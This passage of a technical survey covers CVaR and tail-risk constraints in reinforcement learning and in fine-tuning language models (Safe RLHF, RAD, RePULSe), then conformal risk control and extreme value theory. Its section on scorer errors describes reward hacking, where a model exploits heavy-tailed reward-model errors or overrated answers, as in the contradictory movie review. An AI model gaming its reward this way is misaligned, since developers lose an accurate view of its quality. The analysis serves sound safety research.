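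The Cantelli method met the target in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs, but it lost much of the reward. It also didn't satisfy its own constraint on EcoAnt and PointGoal. At α = 0.02 the limit has to be √49 = 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the median distances for the trained policies were 6.1 and 5.0. At those distances Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The average rates stayed below 2% because the real cost distributions were milder than the worst case. They were still far from normal, since normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations would give violation rates of about one in a billion and one in ten million.

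### The algorithm of Chow and co-workers

In 2017 Chow and co-workers published what became the standard approach to CVaR constraints. It puts the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula into the Lagrangian:

E[R] − λ × (η + E[(C − η)+]/α − b)

The algorithm adjusts the policy, the threshold η and the multiplier λ together:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the reward and cost of each.
2. Raise η if more than αN episodes cost more than η, and lower it if fewer do.
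3. Compute R − λ(C − η)+/α for each episode, and make the actions taken in high-scoring episodes more likely. This combines the ordinary policy gradient with the CVaR policy gradient.
4. Add a step size times (η + average excess/α − b) to λ, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

The threshold has the largest step size and the multiplier the smallest, so that the policy has time to respond to each new penalty.

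Suppose 20 episodes have an average cost of 20, the limit is 25, α = 0.1, η = 30 and λ = 0.5. Two episodes exceed the threshold η, with costs of 40 and 60. Two is exactly αN, so η stays at 30. The excess averaged over all 20 episodes is 40/20 = 2, and the estimated CVaR is 30 + 2/0.1 = 50. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises to 0.75, while a limit on the average cost would have lowered it to 0.45. In the policy update, the penalty is 0.5 × 30/0.1 = 150 for the episode that cost 60 and 50 for the one that cost 40.

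When the expectations are exact, a badly chosen threshold η can't make the constraint too loose. CVaR is the smallest value of the formula over all thresholds, so if the formula is below b for some η, CVaR is too. In practice, a batch of 20 episodes gives a very noisy estimate of these expectations. Chow and co-workers prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, but Tangri and Calliess point out that the method has no safety guarantee during training.

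### A wrapper around ordinary reinforcement learning

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, move the tail from whole episodes to single steps. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy, because the constraint becomes a change to the reward at each step. The method works for all optimized certainty equivalents. For CVaR, with v as the cost of one step and b as the limit on its CVaR, it has these steps:

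1. Start with λ = 0 and a guess for η.
2. Replace each reward r with r − λ × (η + (v − η)+/α − b).
3. Train the policy on the new rewards. Lee and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method.
4. Run a batch of episodes with the new policy. They use eight.
5. Average η + (v − η)+/α over the steps. Raise λ if the average is above b, and lower it if it is below.
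6. Raise η if more than a fraction α of the steps cost more than η, and lower it if fewer do. Return to step 2.

In a task with a speed limit, v is the robot's speed. Let b = 3, η = 2.5 and α = 0.3. A step at speed 3.1 exceeds η by 0.6, so its reward falls by λ × (2.5 + 0.6/0.3 − 3) = 1.5λ. A step at speed 2 is below η, so its reward rises by λ × (3 − 2.5) = 0.5λ.

Lee and colleagues prove that solving the Lagrangian problem gives an exact solution to the original one if, for every threshold in some range around the best one, at least one policy stays strictly under the limit. They also prove convergence to an approximately stationary point, assuming that step 3 finds a nearly optimal policy each time. Finding one takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments they ran a short round of PPO training between updates instead.

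The step-level CVaR can miss an episode that is unsafe throughout. Suppose there are 100 episodes of 100 steps, and each unsafe step costs 1. If one episode is unsafe at every step and the rest are safe, 1% of steps are unsafe, the same as if every episode had one unsafe step. The step-level CVaR at α = 0.3 is therefore 0.033 in both cases, if all steps count equally. The CVaR over whole episodes at α = 0.05 is 20 in the first case and 1 in the second.

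### When the constraint prevents exploration

A tail constraint can also stop an agent from finding a policy that satisfies it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a version of the Guarded Maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path costs 20 if the guard is present and 2 otherwise, and the long path always costs 4. If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is below the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long path satisfies the CVaR constraint.

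Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) learns a cost critic, a network that predicts the distribution of an episode's remaining cost, and applies the multiplier to the predicted CVaR. In some runs, the agent took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimates of the long path's cost, which the agent never corrected because it rarely took that path.

Their remedy, called ORAC, changes how the agent collects data:

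1. Train several cost critics from different random starting points, and two reward critics.
2. For the reward of an action, take the critics' average prediction plus a multiple of their disagreement.
3. For each quantile of the cost, take the average prediction minus a multiple of the disagreement, then average the tail quantiles to get an optimistic CVaR.
4. Lower the weight on cost if the optimistic CVaR is under the limit, and raise it if it is over.
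5. Shift the action a limited distance towards a higher optimistic reward and a lower weighted cost.
6. Train the policy itself on the collected data with the usual cautious objective.

The critics' estimates differ most for places the agent has seldom visited, so the optimism makes the agent explore them. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, and the allowed shift also falls to zero during training.

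| Guard present in | Method | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% of episodes | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% of episodes | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% of episodes | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Each row covers 10 seeds, and failed runs count as 500,000 steps. An agent with a limit on average cost never took the long path. In all cases, McCarthy and colleagues added a small reward in one corner of the maze, because agents in early experiments failed to explore the rest of the long path. ORAC deliberately tries actions of uncertain cost, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine.

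### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is the usual benchmark for these methods. Its simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or running fast, and each unsafe step usually adds a cost of 1. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents on two of its navigation tasks with 10 seeds and a cost limit of 10, then ran 100 test episodes per seed. SAC-Lagrangian limits the average cost, and the other two methods limit the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.25.

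| Method | PointGoal1 reward | Average cost | CVaR | PointButton1 reward | Average cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

The tail constraints cut the CVaR by about two thirds and reduced reward by 7–9% on the easier task and 23–31% on the harder one. Part of the CVaR reduction reflects a weak baseline, because SAC-Lagrangian did not meet even its own limit on average cost. WCSAC and ORAC differ by less than the variation between seeds, so the advantage ORAC had in the maze is not clear here.

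Keswani and colleagues' method, SL-SAC, applies a CVaR penalty and trains its reward critics with added noise. They tested it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. It had the lowest average cost on seven tasks, tying with WCSAC on one of them. On the Walker2d running task, it earned a reward of 3,004 at a cost of 5.1, while WCSAC earned 2,705 at a cost of 29.1. But on all four navigation tasks, a method that limits average cost earned the highest reward among methods under the limit. The main results report only average costs, so they don't show whether SL-SAC controls the tail.

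Lee and colleagues report the average of the last 10 test episodes and give no number of seeds:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

PPO has no constraint here, so a large difference in cost is unsurprising. Zero cost is still a strong result, but we learn little about CVaR from it. Lee and colleagues set the limit to 0 on these tasks, and when costs are never negative, the CVaR is 0 exactly when the average is 0, so constraining either one to 0 has the same effect. Their speed-limit tasks are a better test. On those, η settled at the speed that the robot exceeded in about 30% of steps, as it should for α = 0.3.

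### What goes wrong, and the signs of it

Violations during training are the most predictable problem. If λ starts at 0, the agent ignores the cost until it has incurred enough to raise the penalty. Tangri and Calliess limit how far each update can move the policy and derive a bound on the resulting violation. The bound leaves out estimation errors and becomes infinite when future costs count as much as immediate ones, as they did in the experiments. A plot of the final policy's cost doesn't show violations that happened earlier in training, so a developer training on a real system should track the total number of episodes over the limit since the start.

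The multiplier λ can also oscillate. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so by the time the policy becomes safe, λ is too high and the agent becomes overly cautious. λ then falls until the violations return, and its peaks come after the peaks in cost. In Keswani and colleagues' experiments, the setting that used average cost often oscillated around the limit or exceeded it, and smaller values of α gave lower costs. Lee and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.001 to 0.0000001 before the multiplier settled within 15 million steps.

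The quantity used to update the multiplier λ is worth checking, because it may not be the CVaR. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, raise λ when the VaR plus the average episode cost exceeds the limit. If 99 episodes have zero cost and one has a cost of 100, this sum is 0 + 1 = 1, while the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. With a limit of 10, λ would fall even though the CVaR is above the limit.

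WCSAC adjusts its penalty using the cost critic, so the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the critic's CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root mean squared error of its quantiles. If the critic is accurate except in the worst 1% of cases, where it is 50 too low, δ is 5, and the CVaR is 10 too low at α = 0.05 and 50 too low at α = 0.01. Keswani and colleagues therefore update the penalty weight λ from the CVaR of recent episodes, which avoids the critic's error but depends on a handful of tail episodes. Other methods fit the tail with extreme value theory to make better use of those few episodes. To detect a faulty critic, a developer can compare its predicted CVaR at the start of an episode with the CVaR measured over many new episodes.

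None of these corrections helps if the cost leaves out the harm. In He and colleagues' navigation task, each step too close to an obstacle costs 1, and a collision ends the episode. A robot that crashes at once therefore accumulates less cost than one that passes slowly and safely through a narrow gap. Their results are consistent with this problem. RCPO, which limits average cost, had the lowest average cost of the methods compared, at 1.17, but collided in 4.0% of trials. He and colleagues' method had a cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7%, although the difference in collision rates could be due to chance. Counting collisions separately and watching the lowest-cost episodes would expose this problem.

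## Fine-tuning language models on their worst outputs

Researchers can treat each answer from a language model as an episode of reinforcement learning. The prompt is the starting situation, each token (a word or part of a word) that the model adds is an action, and a score for the finished answer is the return. Tail objectives then apply to language models with few changes, and the main difference is that another learned model produces the score.

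### RLHF and the limit on average harm

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. The result serves as the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives every answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).
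3. The model answers many prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third stage maximises E[r] minus a constant β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

A single score has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. Follow-up work such as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe if its cost is at most 0, so safe answers usually have negative costs.

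Negative costs let very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose 95 answers out of 100 have a cost of −2 and the other five have a cost of 20. The average is −0.9, which satisfies a limit of 0, even though the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. The b/α bound on the CVaR doesn't apply here because it requires nonnegative costs.

Limiting the average cost still helps a lot. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, Safe RLHF shifted the cost distribution of a 7-billion-parameter model downwards on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, though the same cost model was used for both training and evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high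 probability, although the limit still applies to the average.

### Worst prompts and worst answers

Papers on tail-risk training of language models variously define the tail as the worst prompts, the worst answers to one prompt, or the worst of all answers to all prompts. As with images and their perturbations, the choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 100 and any other answer has a loss of 0. Model D gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, in half of its attempts, and never to other prompts. Model E gives a harmful answer to any prompt in 2% of attempts. At α = 0.05:

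| Measure | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR over prompts, using each prompt's average loss | 20 | 2 |
| CVaR over the answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts | 2 | 40 |
| CVaR over all answers pooled | 20 | 40 |

Model E is better by the first CVaR and worse by the other two. Which measure matters depends on how people use the system. Someone who asks model E any question 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A user of model D has to find one of the bad prompts, but then needs only a couple of attempts to get a harmful answer.

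### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, were early to apply CVaR to RLHF. They start from a model fine-tuned only on positive or non-toxic text, then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, 128 in the main experiments, and write one answer to each.
2. Score every answer with a fixed reward model.
3. Keep the answers with the lowest scores. For the first 30 iterations, keep all of them. After that, reduce the number steadily until only a fraction α remains, a soft-risk schedule like the one in CeSoR.
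4. Update the model on the answers kept, using PPO and the usual KL penalty.

Step 3 ranks answers to different prompts against each other, so the tail is pooled across prompts. With one answer per prompt, the algorithm can't distinguish a prompt that usually gets bad answers from an ordinary prompt that happened to get one.

The tail is also much too wide to match the researchers' stated aim of focusing on rare events. For movie reviews, α is 0.4, so the final batches keep 52 of 128 answers. The schedule does not reach that level until iteration 185 of 194, and over the whole run the model trains on nearly three quarters of its answers.

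The update also differs from the CVaR policy gradient, which subtracts the VaR from each loss and so makes every answer in the tail less likely. PPO instead compares each answer with the prediction of a second network trained on the same low-scoring answers, so an answer in the tail can still become more likely if it scores better than predicted. In effect, the method is close to ordinary RLHF with extra training on hard prompts.

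Chaudhary and colleagues used three tasks. In one, the model continues the opening of an IMDB movie review and should make it positive. In the other two, it continues comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) and should avoid toxicity. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on all three tasks and GPT-J (6 billion) on the reviews only. In the table below, higher scores and lower perplexity are better. Perplexity rises when the model gives a lower probability to a fixed set of positive texts, so it measures whether the model still predicts ordinary language well.

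| Task and model | Training | Average score | Tail score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-2 | RLHF | – | −1.16 | 44.3 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | Risk-averse RLHF | – | −0.44 | 47.4 |
| IMDB, GPT-J | RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| IMDB, GPT-J | Risk-averse RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | RLHF | – | 1.69 | – |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | Risk-averse RLHF | – | 2.06 | – |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
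| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | Risk-averse RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

The first and third pairs of rows average three training runs, and the other two pairs come from single runs. The Jigsaw gain is many times larger than the variation between runs. On IMDB reviews, GPT-2's standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.51, so the gain of 0.72 is less certain.

For the IMDB reviews, the "tail score" in this table is the average score on prompts whose own text scores −2.5 or lower. It is not a CVaR, and although it shows how well the model handles hostile prompts, it is a poor measure of the worst text the model might write.

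The higher average scores are surprising, since tail training usually lowers average performance. If RLHF had maximised its objective, no other model could have a higher average reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The gain therefore suggests that the RLHF runs had not converged, or that the risk-averse model moved further from the reference. The higher perplexity fits the second explanation, and Chaudhary and colleagues attribute it to more aggressive changes to the model. On the reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would distinguish the two explanations.

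The GPT-J experiment was limited by memory. It used batches of eight answers, so a tail level of 0.4 leaves only four.

### RAD and whole cost distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate cost model but replaces the limit on average cost. Its method, RAD, compares the trained model's cost distribution with the reference model's, quantile by quantile, again pooling prompts and answers. If none of the trained model's quantiles is higher than the reference model's, its costs are stochastically smaller, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. The trained model's CVaR is then no higher at any α, and neither is any other spectral risk measure, because these are all weighted averages of quantiles.

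Dominance either holds or doesn't, which makes it awkward to train on. RAD instead requires a minimum total improvement κ:

average over quantiles of (reference cost − trained model's cost)+ ≥ κ

This is weaker than dominance, because quantiles that get worse count as 0. Suppose the reference has a cost of 0 on every answer. A model with a cost of −11 on 95% of answers and 1,000 on the rest has an improvement of 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which satisfies the κ = 10 used in the experiments, but its average cost is about 40. Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee that risk is lower by at least κ only if no quantile gets worse, a condition they say typically holds near the end of training.

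A developer can also weight some quantiles more than others. If only the worst 5% count, the model in the example shows no improvement and fails the constraint.

During training, RAD scores sampled answers from both models and solves an optimal transport problem, which finds how to turn one cost distribution into the other with the least movement. The solution gives each answer a bonus that grows with the number of quantiles at or above the answer's cost. As the paper's theorem states it, this bonus depends on an answer's rank and hardly at all on the size of its cost. Answers with costs of 20 and 1,000 both get no bonus if they lie above the highest quantile. The exact gradient of a quantile is also divided by the density of costs at that point, which makes it larger where the tail is thin. Without this factor, training puts less pressure on extreme costs than the objective requires.

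Chittepu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on the BeaverTails data, with three runs per method. The second column of the table gives the share of answers to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model used in training rated as safe. The last three columns give results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. For these, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful. The rows show five of the seven weightings.

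| Weight on the quantiles | Rated safe, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst quantiles only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising as a power of the rank | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

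Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version cut the rate of unsafe answers from Safe RLHF's 7% to 3%. As expected, its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its CVaR was lower. It also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness, as judged by the reward model, while the power and exponential weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The paper claims that RAD in general gives more safe answers, but the methods in the first two rows fall short of 93%.

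On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs, which is 7 to 8 points for each rate. The power weighting leads by 9.7 points, with a variation of 2 to 3 points. Both, like Safe RLHF, beat the reference model easily.

### One model for many tail levels

Every method so far fixes the degree of caution before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give α to the model as an input, so that a developer can change it after training. Their objective takes the worst fraction α of answers to each prompt and averages over prompts. (They attribute the same objective to risk-averse RLHF, although that algorithm ranks answers across the batch.)

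The training procedure is joint descent on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a network that predicts the threshold η for each combination of prompt and α:

1. Draw prompts, and a tail level for each one.
2. Write several answers to each prompt at that tail level, and score them. The score includes the KL penalty for that answer.
3. Move the predicted threshold towards the level that a fraction α of the scores fall below.
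4. Update the model so that scores below the threshold become less likely, with a weight of 1/α on the shortfall.

Of the three ways tested for passing α to the model, writing it in the prompt worked worst. The adopted version stores five sets of small changes to the model's attention parameters, and a small network mixes them according to α. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, was trained at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and its CVaR was then measured at α values in between. Higher scores are better. The score is the negative of a harm cost on the safety task and the probability of positive sentiment on the IMDB reviews.

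| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at the α measured | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model that takes α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

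The single model scored within 0.04 of models trained separately for each α. On the reviews, the worst fifth of answers scored lower after training at α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, than before fine-tuning, although the standard deviation over five runs is 0.25.

The safety results give little reason to make α adjustable. The model trained at α = 0.1 scored better at both levels than the one trained at α = 0.9, so more cautious training had no measurable downside. This may be because the task measures only harm. A model that refused every request might score well on it at any α.

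### Learning to find bad answers

As training succeeds, harmful answers are sampled less often. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in about 1.3% of batches of 128. The other batches do not directly reduce its probability. CVaR training has the same difficulty because it can only rank answers that have been sampled.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to write bad answers. CeSoR's sampler could make episodes harder by changing the environment, but a developer can't turn a dial to get a worse answer to a given prompt. Their method, RePULSe, aims at the distribution

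target probability of an answer ∝ p × e^(−γr)

where p is the main model's probability of the answer and r is its score. The target favours answers with low scores, but only those that the main model might really give. Each step has four parts:

1. The main model writes answers, and an ordinary policy gradient raises its average reward.
2. The second model writes answers to the same prompts. Each gets a weight equal to p × e^(−γr) divided by the second model's own probability of writing it, which corrects for how often the second model produces it.
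3. The main model lowers its probability of these answers in proportion to the weights.
4. The second model trains towards the target, with a loss that pushes it to cover many kinds of bad answer instead of repeating one.

If the second model writes the one-in-10,000 answer 10% of the time, about 13 copies appear in each batch of 128.

Step 3 minimises the tilted risk defined earlier, (1/γ) log E[e^(γL)]. With the loss L equal to −r, the gradient of this risk is 1/γ times the average gradient of log p over the target distribution. RePULSe therefore minimises the average loss plus a multiple of the tilted risk of the answers to each prompt. The tilted risk uses γ in place of α and has no cut-off for the tail.

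Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with ordinary reinforcement learning on DistilGPT2, using one prompt and two-token answers so that they could calculate the exact probability of the model producing words from a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward.

They then trained SmolLM-135M, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B, with answers of up to 100, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. An answer counted as bad if its score fell below a threshold they set by reading examples. Among models with few bad answers, RePULSe had a higher average reward than the alternatives after subtracting the KL penalty. The alternatives included RePULSe without its second model, the learned sampler, which shows that the sampler matters. RePULSe also seemed to resist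 an automated attack that adds a misleading string to the prompt, but this test covered only ten prompts.

RePULSe generates twice as many answers per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as its competitors. This was enough because training had nearly converged. With a weaker KL penalty, which slows training, the competitors given twice as many passes through the data did much better. They also expect the second model to learn poorly when the main model is already well trained, because it then has few bad answers to learn from. The second model is also a hazard, since anyone who obtained it would have a system trained to produce harmful text.

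### The size of the evidence

The methods differ both in the tail they use and in the models they have been tried on:

| Method | What the tail contains | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | No tail, limits the average cost | 7 billion parameters |
| Risk-averse RLHF | Worst answers in a batch, pooled over prompts | 6 billion |
| RAD | High quantiles of cost, pooled over prompts | 3 billion |
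| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Worst answers to each prompt | 8 billion |
| RePULSe | Low-scoring answers to each prompt, weighted exponentially | 1 billion |

None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the most detailed results come from much smaller models than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues leave frontier models to future work. A result on GPT-2 may not carry over to a large chatbot, which gives far fewer bad answers before fine-tuning, so the tail of each batch may contain none.

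RiskPO (2025) also trains language models with a risk-sensitive objective, but to improve accuracy and exploration in reasoning, so it adds no evidence about rare harm.

### When the scorer is wrong

All these methods use a learned reward or cost model to find the tail, so they inherit its mistakes. Harmful answers that it misses never enter the tail. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful and the cost model detects 90% of them. If training removes 99% of the detected harmful answers, the measured rate falls a hundredfold, from 1.8% to 0.018%. The true rate falls only about ninefold, to 0.218%, and nearly all the remaining harmful answers are ones the cost model misses.

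False alarms cause the opposite problem. If 0.1% of answers are harmful and the scorer rates 1% of the harmless ones as equally bad, about ten of every eleven answers with the worst ratings are harmless. With a small α, the model then trains mostly on the scorer's errors, as happens with mislabelled examples in supervised learning. RePULSe's exponential weights are particularly sensitive to these errors. At γ = 1, a harmless answer that the reward model underrates by 10 points gets about 22,000 times its proper weight.

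Scores that are far too high do the most damage when training maximizes the average score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the KL penalty does not prevent a model from exploiting such scores if the scoring errors have a heavy tail. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high reward with a small KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than it.

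When reward errors have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average reward by writing useless text while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 10,000 to some useless text that the reference model writes once in 100 million answers. If the trained model writes it in 1% of its answers, the average reward rises by 100, while the KL divergence is only about 0.13. If errors had a light tail, so that the probability of a score M fell like e^(−M), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 100. Kwa and co-authors measured several reward models and found errors consistent with a light tail, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

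CVaR gives some protection against this exploit. At α = 0.05, the 1% of answers that score 10,000 are among the best, so they don't affect the average of the worst 5%. But in Safe RLHF, a few answers with mistakenly huge negative costs can offset any amount of harm.

A model can raise its CVaR by finding answers that the scorer moderately overrates and giving them wherever it would otherwise do badly. An example in Chaudhary and colleagues' paper shows how this might look. A review opens by calling the film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues it, as the task required, by saying that the acting was fantastic. The sentiment classifier scored the opening alone at −2.99 and the full review at 0.69, although nobody would want such a review.

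A partial remedy is to evaluate with a different scorer from the one used in training. Liu and colleagues had a 31-billion-parameter language model rate their small models' answers. On the safety task, it preferred the separately trained models to the single adjustable one in 52% to 56% of comparisons and almost never preferred the models without fine-tuning. These results agree with the original scores. According to RAD's own cost model, its CVaR version gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as Safe RLHF, but GPT-4o-mini found no clear difference on HarmBench. The two evaluations also used different prompts, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that the cost model was inaccurate.

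Two language models may also share blind spots. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. At α = 0.05 this takes at least 20 answers per prompt, or 2,000 human ratings for 100 prompts.

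## Checking a trained model's tail, including failures too rare to sample

Twenty rated answers per prompt are enough to check a language model's worst 5% of answers, but checking the worst one in a million the same way would take at least a million per prompt. Developers can therefore measure only the moderately rare part of the tail and have to calculate or extrapolate the rest.

### Conformal risk control

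A CVaR estimate on held-out cases, with its standard error, shows how bad the measurable part of the tail is. Many systems also have a setting that trades usefulness for safety, such as how readily a filter withholds an answer. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and co-authors published in 2024, is a way to choose this setting so that the expected loss on a new case is at most a limit b. Every loss must lie between 0 and a known maximum B, and a more cautious setting must never raise the loss on any case. The developer then takes these steps:

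1. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. For each setting, add up the losses on these cases, add B to the total, and divide by n + 1.
3. Choose the least cautious setting for which the result is at most b.

If a failure has a loss of 1 and any other outcome a loss of 0, then with 999 calibration cases and a limit of 0.05, at most 49 cases can be failures, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

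The extra B, the largest possible loss, stands in for the unknown loss on the next case. If the developer could see that case in advance, they would use its real loss instead and choose a setting that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below b. Each of these cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new case would also be at most b. The setting from step 3 is at least as cautious because it uses B, so its expected loss is no higher.

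This guarantee needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the loss distribution, but it requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can lead to a setting with an expected loss above b. It does not cover a particular group of users, or users who change their behaviour after release.

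The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula extends the method to CVaR. The developer fixes a threshold η before looking at the calibration cases, then replaces each loss L with η + (L − η)+/α. As with CVaR constraints in reinforcement learning, if the average of this quantity is under b, so is the CVaR, whatever η is. In step 2, B is replaced by the new maximum, η + (B − η)/α. No setting can pass unless n + 1 is at least B/(αb). With losses up to 100 and a CVaR limit of 20, n + 1 must be at least 100 when α is 0.05 and 5 million when α is one in a million.

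*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal risk control to all optimized certainty equivalents, including CVaR. Calibrating after training can worsen a model's average performance, because training doesn't account for the setting that calibration will choose. The method therefore differentiates through the calibration step during training or fine-tuning. In tests on classifiers' missed detections and on battery storage, this gave better average performance than calibrating a finished model. The developer still needs fresh data for a final calibration, because the model has adapted to the data used in training.

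For language models, the loss that matters is often a human judgement, but the filter uses a machine's score. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate the machine's scores against human ratings. With high confidence, their procedure limits any chosen weighted average of the quantiles of the human-rated loss, such as CVaR. It accounts for disagreement between the scorer and people, as long as people rate enough answers and real prompts resemble those used for calibration.

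If there is too little calibration data, either no setting passes or the only one that does withholds nearly everything. A change in the distribution is harder to notice, so the developer has to keep rating a random sample of new cases and comparing the result with b. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) contrasts these guarantees, which apply at the scale of the calibration data, with extrapolation, which reaches much rarer failures but relies on assumptions about the tail.

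### Fitting a tail and extending it

Extreme value theory (EVT) supplies such an assumption. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = P(L > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ measures how slowly the tail falls. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes an exponential decay. If ξ is positive, large losses are much more common than under exponential decay, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible loss. The developer chooses u, subtracts it from every loss above it, fits σ and ξ to the results, and extrapolates:

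VaR(α) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(P(L > u)/α)^ξ − 1]

CVaR(α) = (VaR(α) + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

Both formulas apply when α is below P(L > u), and the CVaR formula also needs ξ < 1, since otherwise the average loss in the tail is infinite.

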